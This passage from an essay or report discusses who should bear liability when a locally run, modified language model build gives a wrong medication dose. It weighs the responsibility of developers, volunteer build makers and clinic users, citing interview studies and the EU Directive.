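Knowing who is responsible may affect trust. One AI developer told Balayn and colleagues that they felt better about using AI when they knew who would handle a problem. A self-employed user tried not to rely on AI too much because they thought the big companies would probably blame the customer if an answer was wrong. Seven interviewees worried about losing their jobs if someone blamed them for a fault.

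These interviews are only indirect evidence about people who run their own models. Of the 71 participants, 48 worked for two companies that provide language models, and the team recruited its first participants through professional contacts. Companies in these chains also have contracts, support staff and account managers. Someone who downloads a volunteer's build has none of these, so responsibility is probably even less clear to them.

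### Who should answer for it?

Developers know the most about their models, and their corrections reach the most people. A developer who trains a model to warn about weekly medicines helps the users of almost every build, while a volunteer who tests one build helps only the people who download it. Large developers can also insure themselves and spread the cost, which is a common justification for liability without fault. But the developer may have done nothing wrong. Its original weights may give the right dose, its hosted version would have added a warning, and it could neither see nor repair the clinic's copy. If developers had to pay for harm caused by other people's changes to their files, the cheapest response would be to stop publishing weights, and clinics would lose a way to keep patients' data on their own machines.

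The makers of builds and applications control most of what differs between a local copy and the hosted version. Few users could have found the extra marker and default penalty that Pape and colleagues discovered in Ollama, but an application maker can correct such faults for everyone with one update. However, many of these makers are unpaid and do not know what their files will be used for. A volunteer who could be sued over methotrexate would probably stop sharing builds, and users would then have to make their own, often with less skill. The Directive avoids this by excluding non-commercial suppliers, but this leaves a patient with no supplier to claim from when everyone in the chain is a volunteer.

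Only users know what is at stake. The clinic chose to do without the hosted safeguards, knew that a wrong dose could kill, and could have prevented the injury for $2. Making the clinic pay encourages the cheapest precaution. However, people can only guard against risks they can see, and the catalogue gave no sign that the recommended build was less accurate than the original. People are also poor at spotting wrong answers, as Steyvers and colleagues found, so telling users to stay alert would achieve little. The clinic needs a fixed procedure, such as looking up every dose even when the answer seems right.

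For professional use, the case for holding the user responsible is the strongest of the three. Even the hosted version would sometimes have given a wrong dose without a warning, so no improvement by the suppliers would have made it safe to skip the check. That doesn't excuse a company whose software damages a model's answers or whose catalogue recommends a build that nobody has tested. Those failures matter more at home, where the user may have neither the training to doubt a dose nor a colleague to ask, so the companies that choose the defaults should carry more of the responsibility there.
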